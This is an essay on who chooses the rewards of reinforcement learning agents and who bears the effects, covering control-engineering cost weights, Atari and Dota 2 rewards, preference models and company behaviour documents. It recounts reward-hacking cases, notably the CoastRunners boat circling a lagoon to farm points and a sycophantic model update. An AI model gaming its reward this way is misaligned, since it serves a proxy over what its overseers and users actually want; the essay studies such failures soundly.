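# Who Sets the Rewards of AI Agents, and Who Lives with the Results

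## What a reward function is and whose choices it contains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high numerical score. The program, called the agent, observes its surroundings and chooses actions one after another. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action, and the reward function is the rule that turns what happens into a score. Training adjusts the policy to make the total score over time as large as possible. Engineers have applied the method to board games, the cooling of Google's data centres and chatbots. In each case a person or organisation had to decide what would earn a reward, and that decision can affect people who had no part in it and never use the agent.

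### From single rewards to a total

At every step the agent receives one number, its reward. A single reward is a poor guide to a policy, because an action may pay off only much later, so the agent maximises the sum of all the rewards still to come, the cumulative reward. Designers commonly make late rewards count for less than early ones, a practice called discounting. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, the discounted sum is

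$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward that comes ten steps after the next one keeps about a third of its value. Since the agent cannot know exactly what will happen, it maximises the average value of $G_t$ that it can expect.

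*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains this with an imaginary video app. The app starts a video when it is opened and moves to the next one when the user swipes to skip or reaches the end. The agent's action is the choice of the next video, and it observes which videos the user has watched and which she has skipped. A programmer could write the policy by hand, for example "show recent videos on the topic this user most often watches to the end", but that rule would bore some users and never show them new topics they would like. With reinforcement learning, the programmer specifies only a reward and the general form of the policy, a function from the viewing history to the next video. Gilbert and colleagues take total watch time as the natural choice of reward. The agent then recommends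 videos, records how long people watch, and changes its policy to increase watch time, occasionally trying an unfamiliar topic.

The discount factor $\gamma$ can change which videos the agent learns to show. Suppose one policy opens with a shocking clip that holds the user for five minutes before she closes the app, while another shows her four videos that hold her for two minutes each. Without discounting, the four videos win by eight minutes to five. At $\gamma = 0.9$ they still win, by about 6.9 to 5. At $\gamma = 0.5$ they are worth only 3.75, so the agent learns to show the shocking clip. The user, the videos and the quantity measured are the same in every case, and only the $\gamma$ that somebody picked is different.

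### What a person has to choose

The main reason to reward watch time is probably that it is easy to measure, unlike enjoyment. A measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants is called a proxy, and most rewards used in practice are proxies. Gilbert and colleagues point out that nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, but everyone agrees that hitting things is bad, so engineers can at least reward a car for avoiding accidents. But if that reward comes only at the end of an accident-free trip, the agent has little to learn from along the way. Designers therefore tend to add intermediate rewards, each of which is another decision about what counts as good driving.

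Once a reward has several parts, someone has to weight them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the example of a driverless taxi between an airport and a university, which has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The video app would face the same problem if its makers subtracted something for complaints:

$$r = \text{minutes watched} - w \times \text{complaints}$$

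At $w = 10$, one complaint cancels ten minutes of viewing, and at $w = 0$, complaints make no difference to the agent. If the complaints come from viewers, $w$ balances two things that viewers care about. If they come from a musician whose songs other people keep uploading without permission, $w$ sets how much her interests count against the viewers' interests, and she has probably never heard of it.

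The time horizon, or how far ahead the agent plans, raises a similar difficulty. A driverless car with a very short horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. With a very long one, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel, which annoys other drivers and may cause accidents. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a post on the same white paper, adds that changing the horizon can shift costs to others even when the objective stays the same. "Minimise travel time" is a modest instruction for a car that only has to keep to its lane, but if the car plans routes across a whole city, the city may have to pay for new signs, special lanes and tolls.

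Designers also decide whose experience enters the data. At a four-way stop, a car's software might use only the distance to other vehicles, although a human driver would also use pedestrians' glances, hand gestures and horns. Leaving these out makes training much easier. But the Center for Human-Compatible AI notes that a car whose sensors cover only the road surface shifts responsibility for safety onto pedestrians. The video app's log records the swipes and minutes of people with the app open, but not the husband who lies awake because his wife is still watching. The watch-time reward also doesn't account for video makers who turn to outrage because outrage gets recommended. This is an example of what Gilbert and colleagues call exo-feedback, change in the surrounding world that an agent causes and its reward does not record.

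One might hope that mathematics would narrow these choices down. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a goal can take the form of a reward. They start from preferences: a ranking of possible histories, where a history is a sequence of events, including gambles between histories. A reward and a discount that reproduce this ranking exist if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

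- The preferences rank every pair of options, though ties are allowed.
- They contain no cycles.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses their order.
- For any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on that event.

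The factor in the last condition is the discount, so the discount comes out of somebody's preferences just as the reward does.

A setter may want a hard limit instead of an exchange rate, such as "as much watch time as possible, so long as expected complaints stay under a ceiling." Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that goals of this form can violate the conditions on mixing and on gambles. No single reward of the usual kind can express a goal that does.

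The theorem takes the preferences as given and does not specify whose they should be. In the version for practical use, they belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue a goal, and they are defined over what the designer observes. So if two outcomes look identical to the designer, the reward must be the same for both, however different they are for somebody else.

### The people around an agent

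Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls an AI system, but note that these could in principle be different entities. For questions about rewards, it is better to keep these roles separate.

| Role | What this person or body does | In the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Reward setter | Decides some part of the reward, by writing a formula, a list of criteria or a principle, or by rating outputs | The team that settles on watch time |
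| Operator | Runs the agent and can change it or switch it off | The company behind the app |
| User | Deals with the agent directly | The woman who swipes |
| Rater | Compares or scores outputs for training, usually for pay | A contractor who marks recommendations as good or bad |
| Third party | Lives with the effects, but neither sets the reward nor uses the agent | The husband, the musician |

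Raters matter because many rewards no longer start as a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly fit a neural network to people's choices between outputs and derive the reward from that network. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses this method as its example of how to build a proxy. Each rater therefore plays a small part in setting the reward, though usually under instructions that someone else wrote.

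Value-sensitive design, an approach to technology that Batya Friedman and others developed from the 1990s on, offers a coarser but useful division. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected without using it. Operators, users and raters are direct stakeholders, and third parties are mostly indirect ones. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car is hard to classify, because she interacts with it in a sense but did not order the ride and has no say in how the car drives. The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes documents in which designers record such choices, includes one question about interests beyond the designer's and another about parties that the system deals with but whose interests are "not intended to be in scope". The designer answers both questions, and so also decides whose interests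 are in scope.

Sometimes one person fills all the roles. Someone who lives alone and programs her own thermostat sets the target, runs the device, feels the warmth and pays the bill. If she gets the target wrong, she will notice and change it. But this holds only on a small scale, because many smart thermostats together can alter a town's electric load, as Gilbert and colleagues observe, and her neighbours then become third parties.

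In commercial systems, different people usually fill these roles, and the setter's role is often split as well. According to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), reinforcement learning practitioners and experts in the application area typically design rewards together, so the person who writes the reward is trying to capture someone else's preferences. The choice can also move from designers towards users. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on learning rewards from many kinds of human behaviour, notes that an agent which adapts to its end-users takes control away from its designers. That may be welcome in a home robot but not in a driverless car, where designers may need to impose constraints in advance. A car that adapts to its passenger's taste for speed is still no better for pedestrians, because the choice has only passed from one direct stakeholder to another.

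### Mistaken rewards and partial rewards

Korinek and Balwit use two short stories to illustrate different ways developers can go wrong. Ted builds a program to screen job applications. To avoid racial bias, he leaves race out of the training data, but the program picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and its decisions are still biased. Ted's program need not be a reinforcement learning agent, but the same thing can happen with one. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation but carries on.

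Korinek and Balwit call Ted's case a failure of direct alignment, because the system does not serve its operator's goals. They call Mark's a failure of social alignment, because the system serves his goals at the expense of others. In a variant of Mark's story, he is dismayed to learn about the polarisation. The model and its effects are the same, but Korinek and Balwit count this version as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark set too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. Someone watching the system could not tell the two versions apart without knowing what Mark wanted or seeing what he did once he found out.

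*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses $r^*$ for the "true" reward, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. Because $r^*$ is too complex to write down exactly, the agent actually optimises a proxy, $\hat{r}$. A reward is mistaken when $\hat{r}$ differs from $r^*$ in a way that matters. Now let $W$ be a ranking of outcomes that takes everyone affected into account, though whether anyone can construct such a ranking is a hard question. A reward is faithful but partial when $\hat{r}$ matches $r^*$ well but $r^*$ differs from $W$.

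Engineers have tools against mistaken rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* offers one, a score for how closely the ranking of behaviours that a reward implies agrees with a human stakeholder's ranking. In a user study, people who had the score found the task less taxing and more often picked rewards that improved the resulting policy. With only eleven participants, the study is weak evidence about the size of the benefit, but it is easy to see why such a tool would help. The score measures agreement only with the stakeholder whom the engineers consulted, so a reward could agree perfectly with Mark's ranking while everyone outside his company objected to it. Such tools bring $\hat{r}$ closer to $r^*$ without changing the distance from $r^*$ to $W$. They may even make matters worse for third parties, since an agent that carries out a partial wish competently will probably affect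 them more than one that bungles it.

Many setters do care about other people, so better tools for detecting harm could solve part of the second problem too. Korinek and Balwit observe that the two kinds of alignment coincide if whoever sets the goals is perfectly altruistic. But a tool that reveals harm helps only if the setter acts on what it reveals, which is where the two Marks differ. And in Korinek and Balwit's account, a supposed altruist who misjudges what other people want ends up as a dictator. The line between the two problems is also less sharp in practice than in the stories. People often don't know exactly what they want, and a company includes some people who would be dismayed to learn of the harm and others who would carry on. A reward can start as an honest mistake and become a partial one once its setter learns of the side effect and leaves it alone.

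A partial reward does not always do harm. Korinek and Balwit class an effect as an externality when it falls on people who did not agree to it and no compensation is paid. Some externalities are good. For example, a tool that speeds up scientific discovery may benefit society far more than its maker. Korinek and Balwit ask for someone to count the costs and benefits properly, not for every external cost to fall to zero. When the person setting the reward does not want to count them, the remedy has to come from laws, social norms and markets, or from a change in who sets the reward.

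How serious the problem is depends on who sets the rewards of AI agents today, and on how their position differs from that of the control engineers and game designers who set them before. It also depends on how to judge a reward that benefits one group of people and harms another when nobody belongs to both, a question we won't answer by improving training.

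## Control engineers and game designers as reward setters

Control engineers chose goals for automatic machines long before anyone trained a chatbot, and later researchers borrowed rewards from games. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, traces the rewards of past agents to game designers and to researchers in reinforcement learning and control theory. He adds that it matters who designs a reward and who feels its effects, especially if the two groups do not overlap. In the older settings, the gap between the two groups was often small, and where it was wide, other institutions partly compensated for it.

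### Squared error and squared effort

A control engineer designs devices that keep a machine or process where somebody wants it, such as the cruise control in a car. Engineers usually speak of a cost to make small instead of a reward to make large, but multiplying by minus one turns one into the other. The classic cost adds up, over time, how far the system is from its target and how hard the controller is working. Murray (2006), in *LQR Control*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, writes it as

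$$J = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right)dt + \frac{1}{2}\,x(T)^\top P_1\, x(T)$$

Here $x$ lists the deviations from the target, $u$ lists the control inputs, such as throttle or heat, and $T$ is the end of the period. Because the cost uses squares, an error of two degrees counts four times as much as an error of one, and too hot counts the same as too cold. $Q$, $R$ and $P_1$ are matrices of weights. In the simplest case, each has one number per quantity. $Q$ sets how much each deviation matters, $R$ how much each control input matters, and $P_1$ how much it matters to finish near the target. Murray's conditions on the matrices mean that using any control input always adds to the cost, while a deviation may have no weight.

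Once the engineer has picked the weights, the best controller can be calculated. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Linear Quadratic Regulator* call this an automated procedure in which "we have only to decide what figure of merit to use". That decision includes every value judgment in the design. The method does at least make the judgment explicit. In *Linear Quadratic Optimal Control*, Chen points out that the engineer defines the measure of performance ahead of time, whereas in an older approach it stays implicit in settings that the engineer adjusts by hand.

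A thermostat shows what the weights do. Let $x$ be the gap between the room and its target in degrees, and $u$ the rate at which the heater warms the room in degrees per hour, ignoring leaks. With no fixed end, the cost is

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(q x^2 + r u^2\right)dt$$

where $q$ is the weight on discomfort and $r$ the weight on heating. The best controller heats in proportion to the gap, $u = -kx$, so the gap shrinks as $e^{-kt}$. Starting from a gap of $x_0$, the total cost comes to

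$$J = \frac{x_0^2}{2}\left(\frac{q}{k} + rk\right)$$

which is smallest at $k = \sqrt{q/r}$. With $q = r = 1$, a room that is four degrees too cold starts to warm at four degrees an hour, and the gap halves every 42 minutes. If the engineer doubles $r$, the room starts to warm at only 2.8 degrees an hour and the gap takes 59 minutes to halve. Doubling $q$ instead gives 5.7 degrees an hour and 29 minutes. Doubling both changes nothing, since only the ratio counts.

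Each of the three thermostats is optimal for its own weights. No measurement of the room could show which weights are right, because that depends on how somebody trades warmth against fuel. If a tenant sits in the room and a landlord pays for the heating, whoever sets the ratio of $q$ to $r$ settles a dispute between them.

Engineers do have rules of thumb for choosing the weights. An online textbook from Middle Tennessee State University describes Bryson's rule, which sets each weight to one divided by the square of the largest acceptable value. If the largest acceptable gap is two degrees and the largest acceptable heating rate is four degrees an hour, then $q = 1/4$, $r = 1/16$ and $k = 2$, so the heater reaches its limit when the gap reaches two degrees. The client still has to say what is acceptable, but that is easier than choosing the weights directly.

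When several quantities matter, the designer has more choices about what to penalise. In an example with two connected tanks, from a lecture at the Technion in Israel, the designer can penalise errors in either water level, the control effort, or the levels failing to move together. If the tanks supplied different villages, the weights on these penalties would decide which village got the steadier supply, though this decision would enter the formula in the same way as any other.

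The engineer normally chose the weights to meet a specification from an employer or client, such as a carmaker, an airline or a power company. Murray's examples are the sideways position of a simplified aircraft and the speed of a car. A cost function made of position errors and thrust has no term for the people under the flight path. Regulation and licensing protected them instead. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear plants, states license professional engineers, and building codes set minimum standards that a client can't waive. Most of these rules restrict what the finished system may do rather than how the engineer sets the weights. An engineer could favour the client in the cost function as much as the client liked, as long as the system stayed within these outside limits.

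### Wiener on the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* helped found the study of control in machines and living things, worried that such limits might come too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that act so fast that people lack the information to intervene. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

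In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, learns six months too late that he should have stopped, and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles. In another, a machine trained on a war game wins on points but sacrifices national survival. Both are mistaken rewards in the earlier sense, and in both, the people who chose the purpose are among those who suffer. Wiener's "we" includes both the people who set the reward and the people it harms. He comes closest to considering a third party when he retells W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener uses the story to illustrate how literal-minded magic is, and doesn't mention that the son never wished for anything.

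He argued that an off switch is not enough if nobody knows when to use it, just as a patient with sound muscles will fall over if he can't sense his body's position. This lack of information is a more serious problem for third parties than he noted. The factory owner will eventually find the bottles in his own warehouse, but if the factory had fouled a neighbour's well, the person with the switch might never have found out.

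Wiener also saw why mistakes were safer in games than in war. The simplest checkers and chess programs of his day used hand-picked weights for things like pieces gained and freedom to move. Better programs corrected these weights using a record of won and lost games, and after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer. A program for fighting wars could not be corrected the same way, because gathering enough experience of war would probably wipe out humanity first.

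### Scores written for human players

For board games, the reward can simply be the result. Mathewson describes the reward that DeepMind used for its Go program, which was zero at every move, then plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Even this took a decision, because in rare cases the winner depends on which of Go's rule sets is used. The programmers used a version of the rules that gives a computable score for any final position.

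Video games also offer a running score, which gives an agent more to learn from. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, gave researchers a common interface to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. The games were attractive partly because the researchers hadn't made them, since an experimenter who invents both the task and the score can unintentionally favor an algorithm. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) counts the games as free of experimenter's bias because an independent party developed them, and *CALE* (2024) likewise notes that their makers wrote them for human enjoyment. But the makers designed the scoring for human players, and it only had to keep them playing.

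Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same neural network design on seven Atari games, using the change in score as the reward. The design beat earlier programs on six games and an expert human on three. During training, the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, a step called clipping, because rewards of very different sizes make it hard to use one learning rate for every game. High scores range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

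Clipping can change which behavior earns the agent the most reward. Suppose it can spend a minute either collecting ten coins worth one point each or fetching one treasure worth 1,000. The game's designer clearly meant the treasure to be better, but after clipping the coins are worth ten points in total and the treasure is worth one. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations in the game, so the agent also loses information about which situation it is in.

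Clipping rewards usually does little damage. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. Clipping works badly in *Pitfall* and *Skiing*, where the size of a reward indicates how much an action matters, as *First return, then explore* (2020) points out. That project instead multiplied each game's rewards by a constant, which preserves their proportions. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) had already replaced clipping with a method that adjusts to the size of the rewards, to recover what it calls the games' "true rewards". *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards in training but reports the unclipped score, so the researchers judge the agent by a different measure from the one it learns from.

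OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known failure, in which they trained an agent on the unaltered score of *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

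Accounts of this case differ on where the points came from, and therefore on who set the reward. DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward, meaning an intermediate reward, whereas OpenAI attributes them to the game itself. On OpenAI's account, a game designer wrote the score and the researchers made it the agent's objective. The designer had made no mistake, since human players already want to win the race and the score only has to add some fun, but the agent had no goal other than the score.

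### A reward weighted by hand

When OpenAI built an agent for *Dota 2*, its researchers wrote most of the reward themselves. In this game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the agent to win, but a game lasts about 45 minutes and some 20,000 steps, so they added intermediate rewards for things that players generally consider good. Team members chose the weights at the start from their own familiarity with the game and made only minor changes later. Some of the weights were:

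| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| One second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

It is hard to guess the agent's priorities from any single line of this table. The agent is penalized for killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, which are already rewarded, and the researchers wanted to reduce the total. The listed reward for destroying a barracks is larger than the one for winning, but every reward except the one for winning shrinks as the game goes on. After 30 minutes, the others are worth about a fifth of their listed value.

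The researchers also had to decide how much each hero should care about the others. They used a number they called team spirit, $\tau$. If a hero earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar{\rho}$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. At $\tau = 0$ the first hero keeps all 10, at $\tau = 0.5$ it gets 6 and the others get 1 each, and at $\tau = 1$ all five get 2. Berner and colleagues wanted heroes to share rewards fully in the end, but found that a lower $\tau$ early in training helped each hero learn basic skills. They also subtracted the average of the enemies' rewards from every hero's, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. These rules explicitly weigh one group against another, counting teammates' rewards at most as much as a hero's own and opponents' rewards negatively. This weighting was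 uncontroversial because only one team can win under the game's rules.

The team could also check its weights against that result, because its agent would have lost if the weights had rewarded the wrong things badly enough. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained another agent on wins and losses alone. It learned far more slowly, but reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program. The main agent beat the world champions two games to none in April 2019.

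Commercial game studios face a vaguer task, since they may want a character to move in a particular style. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes a character that dragged itself along walls because that was the shortest route. When a penalty for being near walls was weighted too heavily, the character went to the spot farthest from any wall and ignored its goal. The designers who decide on style are often not the engineers who build the agent, so the researchers let a designer pick the better of two clips and fitted a reward to the choices. In their test, 50 comparisons were enough, but the researchers acted as the designer themselves and had not yet tried the method with real designers.

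### Why mistakes were cheap

In most of these cases, somebody could tell whether the system had succeeded, such as whether the thermostat held the temperature or the *Dota 2* agent won. The boat's score was misleading, but anyone watching could see that it never finished the race. Mathewson also describes Sony's driving agent for the game *Gran Turismo*. Its developers rewarded it for progress around the track, and it learned to follow a fast opponent without risking overtaking. They noticed and added a reward for passing.

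The systems were also fairly closed. An Atari game has fixed rules, and the effects of an agent's actions disappear when the program restarts. *Dota 2* was less fixed because its publisher kept releasing new versions, and OpenAI moved its agent to one of them only eight days before the match against the world champions. The team adapted the agent more than twenty times in ten months, partly to keep up with new versions and partly because it was revising the training process and letting the agent handle more of the game. But nothing the agent did in one game changed the next person's game.

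Finally, few outsiders felt the effects. OpenAI opened its *Dota 2* agent to the public for four days, and 3,193 teams signed up to play it. They lost 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Unlike a pedestrian crossing in front of an oncoming car, the players could simply quit, and they abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games they lost.

### From costs to preferences

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that developers applied the methods of control engineering to language, where these conditions no longer hold. They trace a shift from costs to rewards to preferences. On his blog Interconnects, Lambert describes a cost as a formula that an engineer selects, a reward as a looser signal from a game or environment, and a preference model as an approximation of past human choices. At each step the problem becomes less well specified,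 and the resulting agents are "less of solutions and more of best-attempts".

The mathematics of costs and rewards developed around well-defined problems. In the 1950s, Richard Bellman developed a way to calculate the best action now from the value of the situations it leads to. The method's guarantees apply to a closed environment where the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, and don't change over time. Reinforcement learning combined this method with the psychologists' idea of reward, which came from experiments on animal behaviour. Lambert and colleagues say that most of the prominent successes before ChatGPT still had a finite notion of success, such as winning a game or using as little energy as possible.

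Preferences have a separate history, which Lambert and colleagues begin with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, a book that advised people to weigh a good or evil by its probability. Jeremy Bentham later held that everything in life could be weighed, and in 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that a consistent person's preferences can be expressed as expected value. The theorem concerns one person, but today's developers fit a single reward to comparisons from many raters. They then train a language model on that reward, often with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm OpenAI also used for *Dota 2*.

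Lambert and colleagues object that in control, the same state and action always earn the same reward. A rater may judge the same pair of answers differently after a long day of labelling, and different raters want different things. One reward function has to represent them all, and in the work Lambert and colleagues cite, reward models agreed with people only about 60 to 75 percent of the time. A preference model also can't identify a best possible answer, so there is no equivalent of finishing a race. The usual set-up treats a whole answer as one action and gives the reward when the text ends, so it doesn't account for what the reader does next.

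Much of this is persuasive, but it is a conceptual argument, without an experiment to measure how much harm each mismatch causes. It also slightly overstates how objective control engineering is. Lambert and colleagues say that control has ground truths, but the thermostat had an exact optimum only after somebody chose $q$ and $r$. Some uses of language also have checkable results, such as a sum or a computer program that must pass a test. The difference between control and language is clearest where people disagree about what a good answer is.

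Anyone can read the few lines of code that reward a simulated cart for keeping a pole upright, and OpenAI published the reward weights for its *Dota 2* agent in an appendix. But Lambert and colleagues found that developers of language models had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Without access to the reward model, an outsider could test a chatbot for faults but could not inspect the reward used to train it.

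### Dams, power plants and traffic signals

The contrast with control has a weak point, which is that control engineers have always affected outsiders. A dam operator who holds back water to generate power leaves less for farms downstream. A power plant that burns cheaper fuel sends its smoke to people who may not buy its electricity. Even a traffic signal involves a cost of the kind that engineers write down:

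$$J = w_d \times \text{drivers' waiting time} + w_p \times \text{pedestrians' waiting time}$$

If the city sets the pedestrian weight $w_p$ to zero, the signal will favour drivers however long pedestrians have to wait. Some pedestrians never drive, so the reward benefits one group at another's expense, as rewards did long before machine learning.

This objection seems right, so we can't say that control engineers served only clients who had agreed to the results. Where outsiders fared tolerably, the institutions around the engineer were a large part of the reason. A city can require a minimum crossing time, and a licence can require a dam to release a minimum flow of water. Such limits protect people whatever weights the engineer chooses. But the protection often failed. Large dams drove millions of people from their homes in the twentieth century, and many of them had little say.

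The remaining difference is one of degree, but it is considerable. A dam stays in one valley, so officials can usually work out who lives below it and hold hearings before construction. A company can change the reward of a recommendation system used in many countries without telling anyone outside the company. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning lets its practitioners build systems with no precedent in law or policy, and that technology companies escape the ethical standards that apply to experiments on people. They want algorithm designers in safety-critical fields to become more like certified civil engineers.

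Lambert and colleagues' point about checkable success still applies to outside institutions, which need something to check as much as engineers do. An inspector can test a minimum crossing time with a stopwatch. People would have to agree on what to measure before anyone could set a similar limit on a chatbot's effect on its user's family.

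## Who sets the rewards of AI agents today

Nobody could explain the reward of a commercial chatbot or agent the way the control engineer who chose a thermostat's two weights could have explained them to the tenant. Many people set that reward. They work for several companies, mostly never meet, and usually follow instructions from someone earlier in the process.

| Who | What they contribute | Who instructs them |
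|---|---|---|
| Company leaders and policy staff | A document on how the model should behave | The company's owners, within the law |
| Researchers | The choice of reward signals and their weights | Company leaders |
| Raters | Judgments of which answer is better | The developer, often through a data firm |
| Subject experts | Scoring criteria, called rubrics | The developer, often through a data firm |
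| Environment firms | Practice tasks and programs that check the results | The developer that buys them |
| Grader models | Scores for individual answers | Whoever writes their prompts |
| Users | Clicks, ratings and choices between answers | Nobody |

Outsiders can read much of what the first group writes and very little of what the others produce.

### The documents that describe good behaviour

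OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. Microsoft followed with a code of conduct in September 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company drafts the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Much of the work is "translation" of decisions that safety and policy teams have already made. The public can comment, and OpenAI has run consultations, but employees decide what the Spec says. One of the three goals in the Spec's opening is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate.

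*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), names its authors and credits three more people by name, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that the constitution does not flow "from the governed", the Harvard Gazette reports.

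OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The spec rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers who build products on the model direct it within those limits, and users steer it within whatever the developers leave open. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gives the formal order of authority, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline.

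A third party has no level in this order. If a landlord uses an agent to write to a tenant, the agent takes instructions from the landlord but not from the tenant. The tenant's interests count only if an OpenAI rule protects them or the landlord asks the agent to consider them.

OpenAI defends this arrangement by arguing that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It regards benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want models to pursue that goal autonomously. The worry is reasonable, but OpenAI can't avoid such judgments altogether, because it still has to decide which harms to outsiders call for a fixed rule and which ones a user may risk.

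In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle to its Model Spec that agents should limit and disclose the side effects of their actions, for example by preferring steps they can undo. Infobae reports that the October 2026 version makes this a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. A user can override a user-level default with an explicit instruction, whereas no one can override a root rule in conversation. The user who authorises a side effect is often not the person who suffers it. Still, the change may be small in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, and the hard rules against serious harm still apply.

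Neither document is itself a reward. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Azar (2026) reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that its uses include making synthetic training data and ranking responses. A ranking can serve as a reward, so a sentence about honesty in the constitution can lead to one answer scoring higher than another. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec leaves out the training recipe and is usually written for a point between the present and three months ahead.

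OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models do not always follow the guidelines written for them. OpenAI acknowledged this again in October 2026 and said it was exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, said at Harvard that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution 100 percent of the time.

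The documents also differ in their intended readers, since OpenAI writes mainly for people and Anthropic mainly for Claude. Anthropic warns in the web edition of *Claude’s Constitution* that it put precision before accessibility. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany objects that a company that finds its text inaccessible to the public should have made a more suitable version. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic has other models for specialised uses that do not fully fit it.

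### Researchers and their weights

Researchers turn these intentions into numbers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a failed update, OpenAI explains that it trains models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. In the simplest case, the total is a weighted sum, like the video app's reward with its penalty for complaints. A team that adds a signal for popularity therefore reduces the relative influence of safety, even if it doesn't change the safety score or its weight.

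Researchers also choose the tasks a model practises on. If no task involves writing to a tenant, the model gets no direct reward for writing a fair letter to one and has to generalise from other tasks.

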